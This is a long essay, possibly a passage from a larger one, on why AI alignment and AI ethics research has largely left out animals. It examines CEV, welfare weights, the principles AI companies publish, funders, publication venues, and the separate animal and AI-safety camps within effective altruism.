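Baum pointed out that AI designers don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so they would have to make sweeping assumptions. Ziesche's answer is animal welfare science, whose researchers measure stress hormones, body temperature and facial expressions, and observe what animals work to get and what they avoid. Sensors and microchips can collect such data from farm animals, and cameras and satellites can collect some of it from wild ones. Ziesche wants AI systems to analyse the raw data rather than people's conclusions, because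 people have an interest in meat, eggs and land.

Measuring animals' hormones and behaviours would help, but it can't remove human judgement, because someone would have to choose which ones to measure. Gabriel also warns that nobody can work out what ought to happen only by studying what does happen, and this applies to hens as well as people. A sensor may detect that a hen is stressed, but people would still have to decide how much her stress should count against cheaper eggs.

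Ziesche also assumes that all animals prefer to stay alive, and concludes that endangered species should be a priority. That doesn't follow. A tiger may well want to stay alive, but that isn't a wish for more tigers, and a common hen has the same interest in surviving as a rare one.

Aggregation may be the harder problem. Ziesche describes several conflicts:

- People eat animals and destroy their habitats, and some animals kill people.
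- Animals sometimes want things that are bad for them, such as unhealthy food or the chance to scratch a wound.
- Predators can live only by killing other animals.

For the first conflict, Ziesche suggests that AI systems could respect animal rights alongside human rights. He admits this would be similar to the status quo and would like to go further. An AI could apply something like CEV to animals and override their harmful choices, as a vet does by putting a cone on a dog. It could also help reduce suffering in the wild, perhaps even by preventing predation. But he warns that a machine told to minimise suffering could do so by killing every animal painlessly, so he wants the system to give weight to animals' interest in staying alive.

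These difficulties are real, but people raise nearly all of them about human values too. Humans want things that are bad for them, and their interests conflict. Alignment researchers have treated these difficulties as a reason to work on the problem. The difficulty of including animals could explain slow progress, but not why so few people have started working on it.

### Should control come first?

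Many people in AI safety would say that control has to come first. If nobody can make a powerful system reliably pursue any goal, it makes little difference whether the intended goal included animals. Arbital likewise presents CEV as something to attempt only if its builders are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

This is a good reason for many researchers to work on control, but a weaker one for leaving animals out of the discussion of goals. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem now and load in any values later. The methods engineers choose may make some values easier to build in than others. For example, he thinks it may be hard to guarantee that a system that learns by maximising a reward will respect rights. Companies are also choosing values before control is solved, whenever they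 write instructions for raters or principles for a model they are about to sell.

A related defence is that human extinction would be bad for animals too. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate you but could still use your atoms for something else, and Ziesche remarks that this applies to animals too. If an uncontrolled AI would destroy the biosphere, anyone who prevents this protects animals as well as people.

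But preventing extinction is only part of what animals need from AI, because people could survive and animals could still fare badly. An AI system under perfect human control could run more factory farms at lower cost. *Alignment midtraining for animals* raises the possibility that people will take animals to other planets, which could make animal suffering one of the largest moral problems of the far future. Some advocates also think that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. If so, it isn't obvious that extinction would be worse for them than carrying on as now.

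### Would better reasoning lead to better values?

Moret reports a more hopeful defence from Yudkowsky. Many people who eat factory-farmed chicken have never seen inside a chicken shed. If they knew more and thought harder, they might well object, and an AI that followed these informed, considered wishes would protect chickens without anyone having to add chicken welfare to its goals.

Some people close to AI safety also think animal advocates misjudge the field. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, a post addressed to readers who expect superintelligence soon, argues that AI safety researchers already care about all conscious beings. Its author can't think of one who would want sentient beings to be tortured. This may be true, and if so, alignment focuses on humans for some reason other than indifference to animals. But nearly everyone who eats factory-farmed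 chicken would also say they oppose torture, and what matters for animals is how much people will give up to prevent suffering.

Critics doubt that reflection would bring people to agree. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* includes the objection that some people, even after ideal reflection, might want to preserve nature as it is, or live a pastoral life with real, unmodified animals. Either could involve a lot of animal suffering. The animal advocacy organisation Anima International points out in its post *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* that many highly intelligent people who believe in compassion and fairness still give almost no moral weight to animals.

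*CEV: a utilitarian critique* makes the more basic objection that choosing whose minds to extrapolate already imposes a value. Yudkowsky had described CEV as his "attempt not to be a jerk" by imposing his own values on everybody else. The critique also asks why the choice should be humans and not animals.

Some defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) justify its focus on humans by appealing to power. They argue that people will decide what AI systems do, so people have to reach an agreement, and those who care about animals can raise that concern in the bargaining. This may be a realistic account of how the decision will be made, but it is a poor moral defence because it would also have justified leaving out any group of people too weak to bargain.

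Ziesche notes that Bostrom asked whether the volition of higher animals should count, which would be one compromise. Another, mentioned in the encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition*, is to start with humans and include a mechanism that could extend the group later. This would satisfy people who trust reflection, but the original humans would still control whether anyone else was included.

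### The fear that present values become fixed

People have changed their minds about animals before and may do so again, but advocates worry that powerful AI could make this harder. Animal Ethics warns that a worldwide technological infrastructure aligned only with human interests might last for decades or even centuries, because AI systems can copy themselves and keep the same purposes, while each human generation can think again. Anima International goes further, suggesting that shaping the values AI systems learn before people hand over control could be advocates' last chance to influence how animals live.

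Nobody knows whether AI will fix present values in place. Companies now replace their models every few months and can change the principles each time, so those values don't look fixed yet. The fear is about systems that nobody can replace, or that help choose their successors' values.

If it would be dangerous to lock the values of today's meat-eaters into AI, it might also be dangerous to lock in those of today's animal advocates, who could be wrong about predation or the minds of insects. Anima International recognises that if any sufficiently intelligent mind would reach the same moral truth, binding future systems to today's conclusions could cause enormous harm, but if intelligence doesn't lead to moral truth, there is no reason to expect future systems to correct our mistakes. It proposes teaching AI systems broad principles and leaving many of the details to them, though it is unsure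 how much to leave.

Ziesche cites a similar idea from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who wrote that the ethics of AI should stay open to change in case people discover they have made moral mistakes. This seems the most sensible response to the fear. It gives people a reason both to keep AI systems correctable and to include animals now.

### How much do animals count?

Even people who want AI to consider animals disagree about what it should do for them. An Anima International post lists open questions, including whether any farmed animals have lives worth living, how far people should intervene in nature, and how many hours of mild pain are as bad as a minute of extreme pain. The post expresses 98% confidence that AI should treat animals as sentient, but only 70% confidence that AI should work to abolish the slaughter of sentient animals for food, clothing and research.

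Estimates of how much different animals can feel are even less certain. The post cites work by the research group Rethink Priorities that compares animals' capacity for pleasure and suffering with that of humans. For pigs, the median estimate is 0.515, with a 90% range of 0.005 to 1.031. For shrimps, the median is 0.031, with a range of 0 to 1.149. A reader of *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* asked Moret where sentience begins and whether an ant would count as much as a person.

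This uncertainty could change the decision about the barn. Suppose that each hen's loss of 0.1 unit has to be multiplied by some factor k because hens feel less than people do. The total becomes

100 − 1,000k

and the plan loses if k is above 0.1. A colleague of the post's author estimates that the human capacity for welfare is between one and about 100,000 times that of a chicken, so k could be anywhere from 1 down to 0.00001. At one end of the range the barn is a disaster, and at the other it is clearly worth building.

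Leaving hens out sets k to zero, which is also an estimate, and one outside the range. A defender of the human focus could reasonably say that k is too uncertain for engineers to build into a powerful machine, but that concern applies to an estimate of zero too. People can agree on some decisions without agreeing on k. If a change to the barn would spare the hens a lot of suffering at almost no cost, it is a good idea at nearly any value of k above zero. Gabriel's method allows for this kind of agreement because he looks for principles that people can endorse for different reasons.

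### The case for basic alignment

Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer rely on this kind of agreement in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025). They start from the principle that people should prevent harm to animals when this doesn't require significant sacrifice. They argue that developers therefore have strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. Their argument doesn't assume that animals and humans matter equally. They also recommend policies that companies and governments could adopt.

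They also argue that leaving animals out has risks of its own. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) summarises their criticism that RLHF, constitutional AI and deliberative alignment take no account of animals. They expect language models to spread harmful attitudes to animals and misinformation about their needs, and think that people's emotional and educational relationships with chatbots will strengthen the effect. Tests of models' answers have so far given this hypothesis mixed support.

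Animal Ethics places basic alignment between two other levels. At the least demanding level, models would only have to avoid trivialising animal suffering or leaving it out of their answers. At the basic level, systems would change what they do when this requires little sacrifice, for example by adjusting a self-driving car's route. At the most demanding level, they would accept significant sacrifices in other goals to avoid harming any sentient being. Animal Ethics considers this level consistent with equal consideration but hard to put into practice now.

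The barn shows what basic alignment would and wouldn't achieve. Suppose that better ventilation and more space would halve the hens' losses and cost each villager 0.02 units. An AI system with basic concern for animals would recommend the change. It probably wouldn't recommend giving up the barn, because that would cost every villager a whole unit. Yet if the hens had full standing, the improved barn would still be a bad idea:

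100 × 0.98 − 10,000 × 0.05 = 98 − 500 = −402

In a 2026 commentary in the same journal, Coghlan and Parker objected that basic alignment is sometimes not enough. Their point seems strongest for systems built solely to manage animals. A chatbot can take hens' welfare into account with almost no sacrifice, because most of its conversations are about other things. For a system that runs a chicken shed, nearly every serious improvement costs money, so a rule that applies only when the cost is small would leave most of the suffering in place.

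Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer largely agreed. They replied that they had proposed a basic level for practical reasons, not because they thought animals were owed nothing more. They accepted that the right level depends on how people use the system, and said developers should go beyond the basic level as this becomes feasible and desirable. The two sides now seem to differ mainly about what to ask for first.

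"Significant cost" also needs a definition, because a poultry company and an animal charity could both accept the principle and still disagree about nearly every case. Anima International suggests training AI systems on many specific decisions that most people would accept, and letting them infer the general rule. For example, a company's purchasing system should choose higher-welfare eggs even if they cost reasonably more, and a system that helps develop cosmetics should choose alternatives to painful animal tests unless this would cause considerable harm. The post leaves open whether a model trained on easy cases would handle the hard ones well.

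Some alignment researchers have begun to treat animals as part of the subject of alignment. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is mostly about how AI could help people flourish, argues that alignment must explicitly weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals. It suggests using existing frameworks to assess animals' physical and mental wellbeing. Its discussion of animals is short and doesn't specify how to make the trade-off.

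### What AI companies' principles say about animals

A few companies now train the models that most people use, so their published principles may matter more than any academic definition. Until recently, these principles left animals out. *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* found no mention of animals in OpenAI's Charter or in Anthropic's earlier constitution, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among other sources.

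Anthropic has since changed its position. According to Animal Ethics, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 refers explicitly to the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings. Animal Ethics calls this a limited step but argues that it shows including animals is technically feasible.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a duty to humanity. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, describes how its models should behave and lists benefiting humanity as one of three broad objectives. The February 2025 revision of Google's AI Principles, first published in 2018, refers to human rights and international law but doesn't mention animals.

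Anthropic included animals even though it competes in the same market as the other two companies and uses similar training methods, which suggests that the omission was avoidable. This doesn't necessarily mean that Claude treats animals much better. Anima International thinks that a constitution can teach a model which principles to consider, but doubts that it can control how much weight the model gives to each. In CaML's travel-agent test, the Claude models' results improved sharply once the instructions mentioned animal welfare, which is consistent with that doubt.

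## Do funding, employers and publication venues keep the subject small?

A company can choose to mention animals, as Anthropic did. Researchers have less freedom because they need a salary and somewhere to publish. If funders, employers and editors had no interest in animals, the subject could have stayed small even though many researchers cared about it.

The records of the early papers give this explanation only modest support. Their authors found enough money and apparently had little trouble getting published, although one has said that he and his co-author adjusted their paper partly to suit the funders. Funding and venues seem to have influenced which questions people studied more than whether they could study the subject at all.

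### Who paid for the early papers

Most of the early papers took few resources to write. Ziesche wrote *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* at AI Policy Labs in New Delhi without external funding. The journal *Philosophies* received it on 23 March 2021 and accepted it two weeks later for a special issue on the perils of AI. Owe and Baum reused data on AGI projects that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had compiled for its 2017 and 2020 surveys. Bossert and Hagendorff wrote *Animals and AI. The role of animals in AI research and application* (2021) as academics at the University of Tübingen.

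Singer and Tse had a grant for their 2022 paper from two Princeton University centres, the Center for Information Technology Policy and the University Center for Human Values, where Singer was a professor. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, paid the journal to make the paper free to read. The Princeton grant also supported Tse's work on *Speciesist bias in AI*, and a German research cluster on machine learning in science supported Hagendorff's work on the same study.

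| Paper | Published in | Funder or employer |
|---|---|---|
| Ziesche, 2021 | *Philosophies* | No external funding |
| Owe and Baum, 2021 | *AI and Ethics* | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
| Bossert and Hagendorff, 2021 | *Technology in Society* | University of Tübingen |
| Singer and Tse, 2022 | *AI and Ethics* | Two Princeton centres; Open Philanthropy for open access |
| Hagendorff and colleagues, 2022 | *AI and Ethics* | German Research Foundation; the Princeton grant |
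| Coghlan and Parker, 2023 | *Philosophy & Technology* | University of Melbourne; an Australian Research Council centre |
| Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025 | FAccT | AI for Animals |

Most of the funders in the table are universities and public research councils. None had animals as its main concern until 2025, when the advocacy group AI for Animals supported the FAccT paper. Several authors seem to have written about animals using money or salaries meant for something broader. That is common in philosophy, where writing a paper may take little more than an academic's time.

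Three of the papers appeared in *AI and Ethics*, which published its first volume in 2021. A new journal has space to fill and may be more open to unusual subjects. *Philosophy & Technology* has hosted a debate, publishing Coghlan and Parker's framework for harms to animals, Bossert's commentary on it and the pair's 2024 reply. It then published *AI Alignment*, in which Singer, Tse and two others argued for basic concern for animals.

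None of the papers before 2025 appeared at FAccT or AIES. This doesn't mean that the conferences rejected them, since philosophers usually publish in journals. *Speciesist bias in AI*, however, is a study of image and language models and would have suited either conference. There is no public record of whether it was submitted.

Funding statements are also biased, because they exist only for finished papers. If a researcher failed to get a grant to study hens and studied something else instead, the table would not show it.

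### What Tse said about his funders

The clearest evidence that funders influenced the work comes from Tse. A reader asked him online how the 2022 paper was relevant to AI alignment, and complained that it didn't discuss the possibility that misaligned AI could wipe out animals. Tse replied that he and Singer had left out alignment and anything "futuristic-sounding" to stay close to the usual conversation in AI ethics and to "cater to the taste of our funder", meaning the two Princeton centres.

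In the same exchange, Tse said he shares the view that extinction could be better for most animals than the lives they have now, but that he and Singer probably couldn't and shouldn't say such things in a paper meant to introduce a new field. This further reason for caution concerned readers, and he didn't mention money.

The comment is good evidence about one paper, because Tse co-wrote that paper and had no obvious reason to invent an unflattering motive. It also helps explain why the paper made little impression on people in AI safety, since the authors deliberately left out the part most relevant to that field. The reader who asked the question looked for a link to alignment and found almost none.

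But Tse was describing what he thought the funders would like, which doesn't establish that Princeton asked for anything. The funders may not have minded a section on superintelligence. He also gave two motives without saying which mattered more. Even with no grant, an author introducing AI ethicists to animals might well have started with farms and cars. The funders' taste affected which kind of AI the paper discussed, but it didn't keep animals out, since the centres paid for a paper entirely about animals.

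Tse said at the time of the omission that he and Singer might write about alignment later, and in 2025 they did. At most, the funders' preferences delayed that argument by about three years, although an author without Singer's reputation might have found it harder to return to the subject.

Other researchers may trim their proposals in the same way without saying so. One candid comment isn't enough to establish how common this is, but it shows how trimming can happen without a funder refusing an application.

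### What AI ethics money is usually for

The 2025 AIES *Call for Papers* lists international organisations, governments, universities, corporations and philanthropists among those who have recognised the need for work on AI ethics. They usually fund work on human problems. In 2019, for example, the US National Science Foundation and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI, with topics such as explainability, accountability and harmful bias. A researcher could perhaps have proposed work on pigs and dogs under "bias", but would have had to persuade reviewers that the word applied to animals.

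Company programmes sometimes support work on nonhumans. Microsoft's AI for Earth, for example, supported Wild Me, eMammal, NatureServe and Zamba Cloud, all of which focus on conservation. A researcher who wanted to study overcrowding in chicken sheds would have struggled to present it as biodiversity work.

Public funding has been more flexible. The University of Melbourne runs a research programme on AI, technology and animals with a centre funded by the Australian Research Council. The programme covers veterinary medicine, intensive farming, poaching and the way language models portray animals. CETE-P, a centre for environmental and technology ethics in Prague, has an EU Horizon grant and lists a paper on how AI changes relations between humans and animals. These cases make it hard to argue that public funders exclude the subject, but they don't prove that the funders wanted research on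 animals, since a large grant to a centre leaves its staff some choice of topics.

Some calls for proposals name animals, although some of these treat the animals as products. Singer and Tse found several competitions in Taiwan for ideas on using AI in factory farming, along with start-ups working on pigs, dairy cows, fish and shrimp. Researchers can therefore apply for money specifically to use AI on farms, but those who want to study whether the animals are better off usually have to fit the question into a grant about something else.

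### Do conferences and journals ask for papers on animals?

The organisers of the AI ethics conference AIES describe its subject in human terms. Their 2025 call for papers is about the impact of AI systems on "human societies", and their call for the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) describes AI as shaping governance, labour, knowledge production and social relations. An author could still submit a paper on farmed fish, but would have to explain why it belonged.

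FAccT's organisers describe its scope more broadly. For both 2026 and 2027, they welcome work on "all areas related to the sociotechnical nature of computing", meaning computing together with the people and institutions around it. They invite computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars. The organisers of EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and algorithms, say that their list of topics isn't exhaustive. They also accept "problem pitches", which would suit someone introducing a neglected problem without results yet.

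A conference's broad description of its scope doesn't guarantee that a paper will get a suitable reviewer. FAccT matches papers with reviewers using focus areas that authors choose. A study of whether an AI system reduces stress in hens needs a reviewer who understands both machine learning and animal welfare science, and a fairness conference may have few such people. The 2026 programme chairs acknowledged that interdisciplinary work can be difficult to place (FAccT, 2025). This affects many subjects, but it may be worse for animals because so few reviewers have worked on them.

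The paper by Kanepajs and colleagues avoided most of this problem because it presented a benchmark for language models, which FAccT reviewers know how to judge whatever their views on animals. Other researchers could do the same, though this approach favours questions that a benchmark can test. A year of observation in a chicken shed might reveal more about how AI affects animals but be harder to publish at such a conference.

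In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including ethical aspects and future effects on society. It later replaced the statement with questions in a checklist. The 2020 instruction didn't mention animals, so a paper on monitoring pigs could satisfy it by discussing farmers' costs and jobs. Most authors could have answered an extra question about animals in a few seconds, since most machine learning papers have nothing to do with animals.

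At least one recent call does name animals. *Call for Papers* (Faria, 2025) invited submissions to a special issue of *The Journal of Ethics* on AI and animals, with topics including precision farming, alternatives to animal testing, the suffering of wild animals and the expansion of human and animal life beyond Earth. Catia Faria, a philosopher in Madrid who has written a book on the ethics of helping wild animals, is editing the issue with Tse. The issue gives authors a respectable place to publish, but its editors were already working on animals, and the journal covers ethics in general.

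### The lesson from animal-computer interaction

Lack of a venue can't be the whole problem, because computing researchers who work on animal-computer interaction have had one for years. Mancini's 2011 manifesto gave the field a purpose, and researchers have since held conferences in cities such as Glasgow, Haifa and Atlanta. According to Robophilosophy's *ACI Conference in Switzerland*, Bendel will host the next conference from 2 to 5 December 2026, the first in continental Europe.

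The field's researchers treat animals as users or participants, and study what a dog can operate or how a device affects an animal's behaviour and wellbeing. Mancini called this approach non-speciesist, and in some ways it requires more of designers than most AI ethics does. For example, a researcher building a device for a dog has to find out whether the dog wants to use it.

This approach suits animals that people design things for, but it is less suited to the animals that AI affects in the largest numbers. A broiler chicken isn't the user of the system that controls her shed, and nobody is likely to redesign the system because she dislikes it. The ethical question about her is whether the shed should operate that way at all. Researchers could raise it at a conference on animal-computer interaction, but the people who write AI principles and fairness tests mostly go to other conferences.

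A separate venue for work on animals and computers may have reduced the pressure on AI ethics to cover animals. Editors elsewhere can redirect papers to it, and researchers who know about it may never submit to FAccT. This is speculation, but it fits the separation between the fields. It also suggests that a new journal for AI and animals would produce more papers without necessarily attracting more readers from AI ethics.

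The two groups have started to overlap. Robophilosophy's *From CLEANINGFISH to Gillbert* lists the technology ethicist Arianna Ferrari and Antoine Goetschel, a former official animal lawyer for the canton of Zurich, among the announced speakers for the Swiss conference. A 2025 book, *Animals, Ethics, and Engineering*, has chapters by Mancini and Fiona French, who design technology for animals, and by Bossert, Hagendorff and Bendel (Robophilosophy's *When Animals Meet Machines*). A workshop on AI and animal communication that year included the ethics of using AI in animal research among its topics (Robophilosophy's *Tech for Tails*). Most of these links are recent and came more than a decade after Mancini's manifesto.

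### What buyers want

Singer and Tse also offer a commercial reason for the neglect: companies build what their customers will buy. Their best example is the seasonal crab migrations in Colombia, Cuba and Christmas Island, when tens or even hundreds of millions of crabs may cross the roads and one short drive could kill or injure hundreds. Singer and Tse think a self-driving car should refuse to drive over the crabs, even if the law allows it, but they recognise that few people would buy a car that refuses to take them where they want to go.

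Suppose one manufacturer supplies a tenth of the cars on an island and programs them to stop for crabs. If all its customers switch to a rival, the manufacturer loses its sales and as many crabs die as before. Singer and Tse conclude that AI ethics for commercial products can't get too far ahead of buyers' ethical views. They suggest starting with animals that a car can easily identify. Some carmakers have already done this for large animals, partly because hitting a moose endangers the people in the car.

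The example also suggests that a rule binding all competitors can remove the disadvantage that prevents a company from protecting animals on its own. The authorities on Christmas Island close some roads when many crabs are crossing. A closure applies to every driver, so no manufacturer loses customers by respecting it.

On farms the conflict is sharper, because the buyer earns money from the animals. A producer will pay for software that finds a sick bird early if a treated bird is worth more than a dead one. Software that recommends keeping fewer birds in each shed would be much harder to sell, even if it did more for the birds. A developer that cares about chickens may still build the first kind because, like most businesses, it responds to its customers.

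Commercial pressure can help animals too. Singer and Tse describe a company that uses a neural network to look for plant chemicals that imitate the taste of animal products, and two others that use machine learning to develop cultivated meat. They also cite a KPMG survey in which more than 90% of executives expected the ethical effects of their AI systems to influence their company's reputation. But concern for reputation protects animals only when the public notices and objects to how they are treated, so it helps dogs more than mice.

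These incentives explain companies' products better than academics' papers. AI ethicists don't sell the products they study, and they have often criticised profitable ones such as face recognition. Employers do sometimes object to research, and Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Research on those risks continued because many people outside Google also worked on them. An employer could more easily discourage a subject with only a handful of researchers, but nothing in the history of the early animal papers suggests that any employer tried.

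### Was little funded because little was proposed?

Perhaps funders and editors supported few projects on AI and animals because few people proposed any. The early papers fit this explanation well. Ziesche worked without a grant, and almost anyone with a university job could have written a short philosophical paper. Thousands of such people were writing about AI by 2021, and lack of money can't explain why nearly all of them chose another subject.

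Some of the people closest to the subject also acted as if it had too few researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, Baum and Owe (2023) encouraged environmental ethicists to work on AI, arguing that they had important contributions to make and that the work would be worth their time. There would have been less need to recruit people if good proposals had already been waiting for funding.

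There is some evidence that a lack of money did limit research on neglected minds in at least one organization. In a discussion under *Steering AI to care for animals, and soon*, a representative of the Sentience Institute wrote that it rejected dozens of highly qualified applicants in every hiring round, including people with good ideas for new projects, and had substantial room for more funding. But the institute had no project solely about AI's effects on animals at the time, although some of its work touched on them. More money might have gone mainly to research on digital minds, so the institute's priorities mattered as well as its budget.

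The cost of research also depends on its method. Philosophers need little money to argue that AI ethics should include hens, but measuring what an automated shed does to hens takes access, equipment and perhaps a year of observation. A shortage of money therefore better explains the lack of measurements than the lack of arguments. It may also partly explain why researchers on this subject have produced many tests of chatbots, which are fairly cheap to run, and so little data on animals.

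The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Tse and Singer kept alignment out of their paper partly because they expected their funders to prefer something else. Other researchers may never propose a project on animals because they expect a refusal. A funder would then receive few proposals and could honestly say that there was no demand. To an outsider, this would look like a lack of interest among researchers.

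Funders and conference organisers could find out whether researchers rarely propose work on animals or whether reviewers turn it down. A research council could count the AI ethics applications that mention effects on animals and compare their success rate with that of the rest. The chairs of FAccT and AIES could do the same with submissions. If almost nobody had applied, advocates would do better to recruit researchers than to lobby funders. If many had applied and failed, the funders and reviewers would need to explain why they rejected the work.

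## Why did effective altruism keep its animal work and its AI work apart?

Few people in effective altruism (EA) worked on AI and animals together before about 2023, though the movement was the obvious source of proposals linking the two. Its members use evidence and reasoning to decide where help does the most good. Many campaign for farmed animals or fund those who do, and many others work on AI safety. The two groups share donors, conferences and a discussion site, the EA Forum.

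Most explanations for the separation come from participants describing themselves or their colleagues, and nobody seems to have tested them. The most convincing is that funders and advocates built separate teams with separate measures of success, and a project on AI and animals would have scored badly on both. Many people in AI safety also thought human survival had to come first.

### Where the money goes

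The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), entered both fields at the same time. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger dates its first AI safety funding to 2015, the year it also hired Lewis Bollard to lead its farmed animal giving.

The funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

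The funder reports that its funding for farmed animals is growing too, but gives no amount. Farmers Weekly's *Silicon Valley cash shapes UK animal welfare agenda* puts the programme's commitments at "hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide", including £10.2 million for the charity Compassion in World Farming between 2021 and 2025. If that means $200 million to $900 million over ten years, the average is $20 million to $90 million a year. The top of that range is about a quarter of what AI safety received in 2025, though funding for farmed animals in recent years could be well above the average.

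AI safety's funding lead over animal work may be fairly new. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an analysis that found about $336 million in AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of the funder's total. The funder's own count shows half that amount granted in 2024 alone, so the analysis probably used a narrower definition or an incomplete year. But if the analysis is even roughly right, AI safety was a modest part of the budget when the two fields were growing apart, and the present funding gap can't explain how the separation began.

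Smaller funds also specialise. *May 2022 to March 2024* (Linch, 2024) reports that the EA Animal Welfare Fund paid $7.1 million to 109 recipients over 23 months. In late 2025 the fund expected to give over $6 million that year (EA Animal Welfare Fund, 2025). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a fund for AI work that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects.

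EA Funds' *July to December 2025* records 134 applications to the Animal Welfare Fund, of which the fund approved 21. These totals don't show how many applications concerned AI. Coefficient Giving's post on AI funding has no figure for work that joins the two causes. One small early example of funding for such work is the payment of the open-access fee for Singer and Tse's 2022 paper.

### What members would fund

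EA members care about animals more than this gap might suggest. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss asked roughly 1,850 people how much priority EA should give each cause. About 70% put AI risks at or near the top, and about 55% put animal welfare there. Only these two causes had risen in the ratings since 2022. On average, respondents wanted about 24% of EA's resources to go to near-term work for animals and about 35% to "longtermist" causes, which include AI risk.

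People who were more involved in EA rated both AI risks and animal welfare higher than less involved people did. So the separation probably wasn't due to core members caring about AI but not animals.

But averages can't show whether the same individuals favour both causes, and someone could easily hold the beliefs associated with one cause without those associated with the other. Pedersen and Moss found that people who prioritised AI risks tended to think that the very long-term future matters most, and were more comfortable supporting projects that were unlikely to succeed but had a large potential benefit. People who prioritised animal welfare were more likely to think that ants can feel pain.

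The survey categories also separate animals from AI. In a smaller survey of about 600 members in the winter of 2023–24, respondents allocated an average of 23.2% of EA's resources to AI risk and 23.8% to farmed and wild animals combined, but there was no category for work on both. In the 2024 survey, the choices were longtermist causes, near-term causes focused on humans, near-term causes focused on animals, and "other". A respondent who wanted to influence how AI treats animals in 2100 had no obvious category for that work.

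### Separate teams and ways of counting

Bollard's team can count its results. In his letter, Berger credits the funder's work with improving the lives of over 3 billion farmed animals, largely by getting companies to promise better conditions in their supply chains. He projects that these reforms, if they last, will help another 10 billion over the next ten years. These are the funder's own estimates, but a campaigner can at least check whether a company has stopped buying eggs from caged hens.

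Nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen, so for AI safety Berger describes the people and organisations the funder supported early instead of giving a comparable number. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five participants, and recent ones have had around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its former participants now work full-time in AI safety and security.

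A project on AI and animals does poorly by either standard. It can't be credited with moving hens out of cages this year, and it doesn't obviously add to the number of people preventing a catastrophe. This is an inference from how Berger describes success, not a reason he gives for the separation, but it would explain why two teams that both liked the idea might each expect the other to fund it.

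Animal advocates had their own reasons to stay with familiar work. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' *2022 Effective Animal Advocacy Forum Survey* wanted to spend the largest share of the movement's resources, 34%, on targeting businesses, followed by 28% on government institutions. Either could include work on AI, but campaigners already knew how to change an egg buyer's purchasing policy, while in 2022 few advocates could have said what they wanted an AI company to do.

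Some advocates saw a problem with this focus. Rethink Priorities' *2024 Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum* (2024) reports that the 32 participants who met that May named the lack of long-term theories of change (accounts of how an activity is supposed to lead to a result) as one of the movement's main challenges. Advocates who plan only a few years ahead are likely to think of AI as a tool for running campaigns and not as something that might determine how animals live.

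Careers also kept people apart, even within the same funder. Berger spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing. He was glad that colleagues worked on AI, but at first he doubted that their work was as important or tractable as they believed.

One of the fullest early arguments for joint work appeared on the EA Forum around the end of 2023. The writer had spent two years in animal advocacy and described their interest in AI as amateur. They proposed fellowships to move people between the fields in both directions, and wanted introductory AI safety courses to cover animals. People were evidently entering one field without learning much about the other.

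### Survival first

A person who works on wild animal welfare replied that most EA members in AI safety mainly want to prevent human extinction. The respondent supported this priority partly for animals' sake, because wild animals would keep suffering after humans went extinct, with nobody to help them. This argument assumes that AI would kill people but leave other animals alive.

Urgency strengthens the priority. Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform the world within the next few years, and it expects to keep rejecting even good proposals to concentrate on the work it considers most important. Staff time is the main limit on its growth. A grantmaker in that position has little reason to spend a week reviewing an unfamiliar proposal about animals.

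Others share Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI aligned with people's considered wishes would protect animals anyway. In a 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, one critic answered that humanity already looks like an unaligned superintelligence from an animal's point of view. People have become far more capable and have used that capability to override animals' most basic interests, often for trivial benefits. The critic sees no more reason to assume that people become kinder as they become more capable than AI safety researchers see to assume it of machines.

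I find this convincing against anyone who relies on intelligence alone, but less so against someone who relies on human reflection, because most people already have some concern for animals, while the AI that safety researchers fear might have none for people.

### Is joint work worth doing?

The advocate who wrote around the end of 2023 argued that AI could greatly improve human lives, for example through economic growth and better healthcare, and still be a disaster for animals. The advocate thought preventing this would take deliberate effort, but expected most of it to come from animal advocates making society more compassionate and AI safety researchers keeping AI under control, not from people working across both fields. This is an argument for having a small group connect the two fields rather than merging them.

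The person from wild animal welfare raised an objection that EA members call suspicious convergence. The best project for one goal is seldom also the best for another, so people should be wary of claims to have found one that is. They doubted that any way of making AI better for animals would also be among the best ways to prevent extinction. They still supported such work for its own sake, but wanted advocates to be open about this with partners in AI safety.

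The objection is sound, but separate budgets can make it look stronger than it is. Suppose a funder can score three projects on a single scale:

| Project | Benefit to human survival | Benefit to animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 14 |

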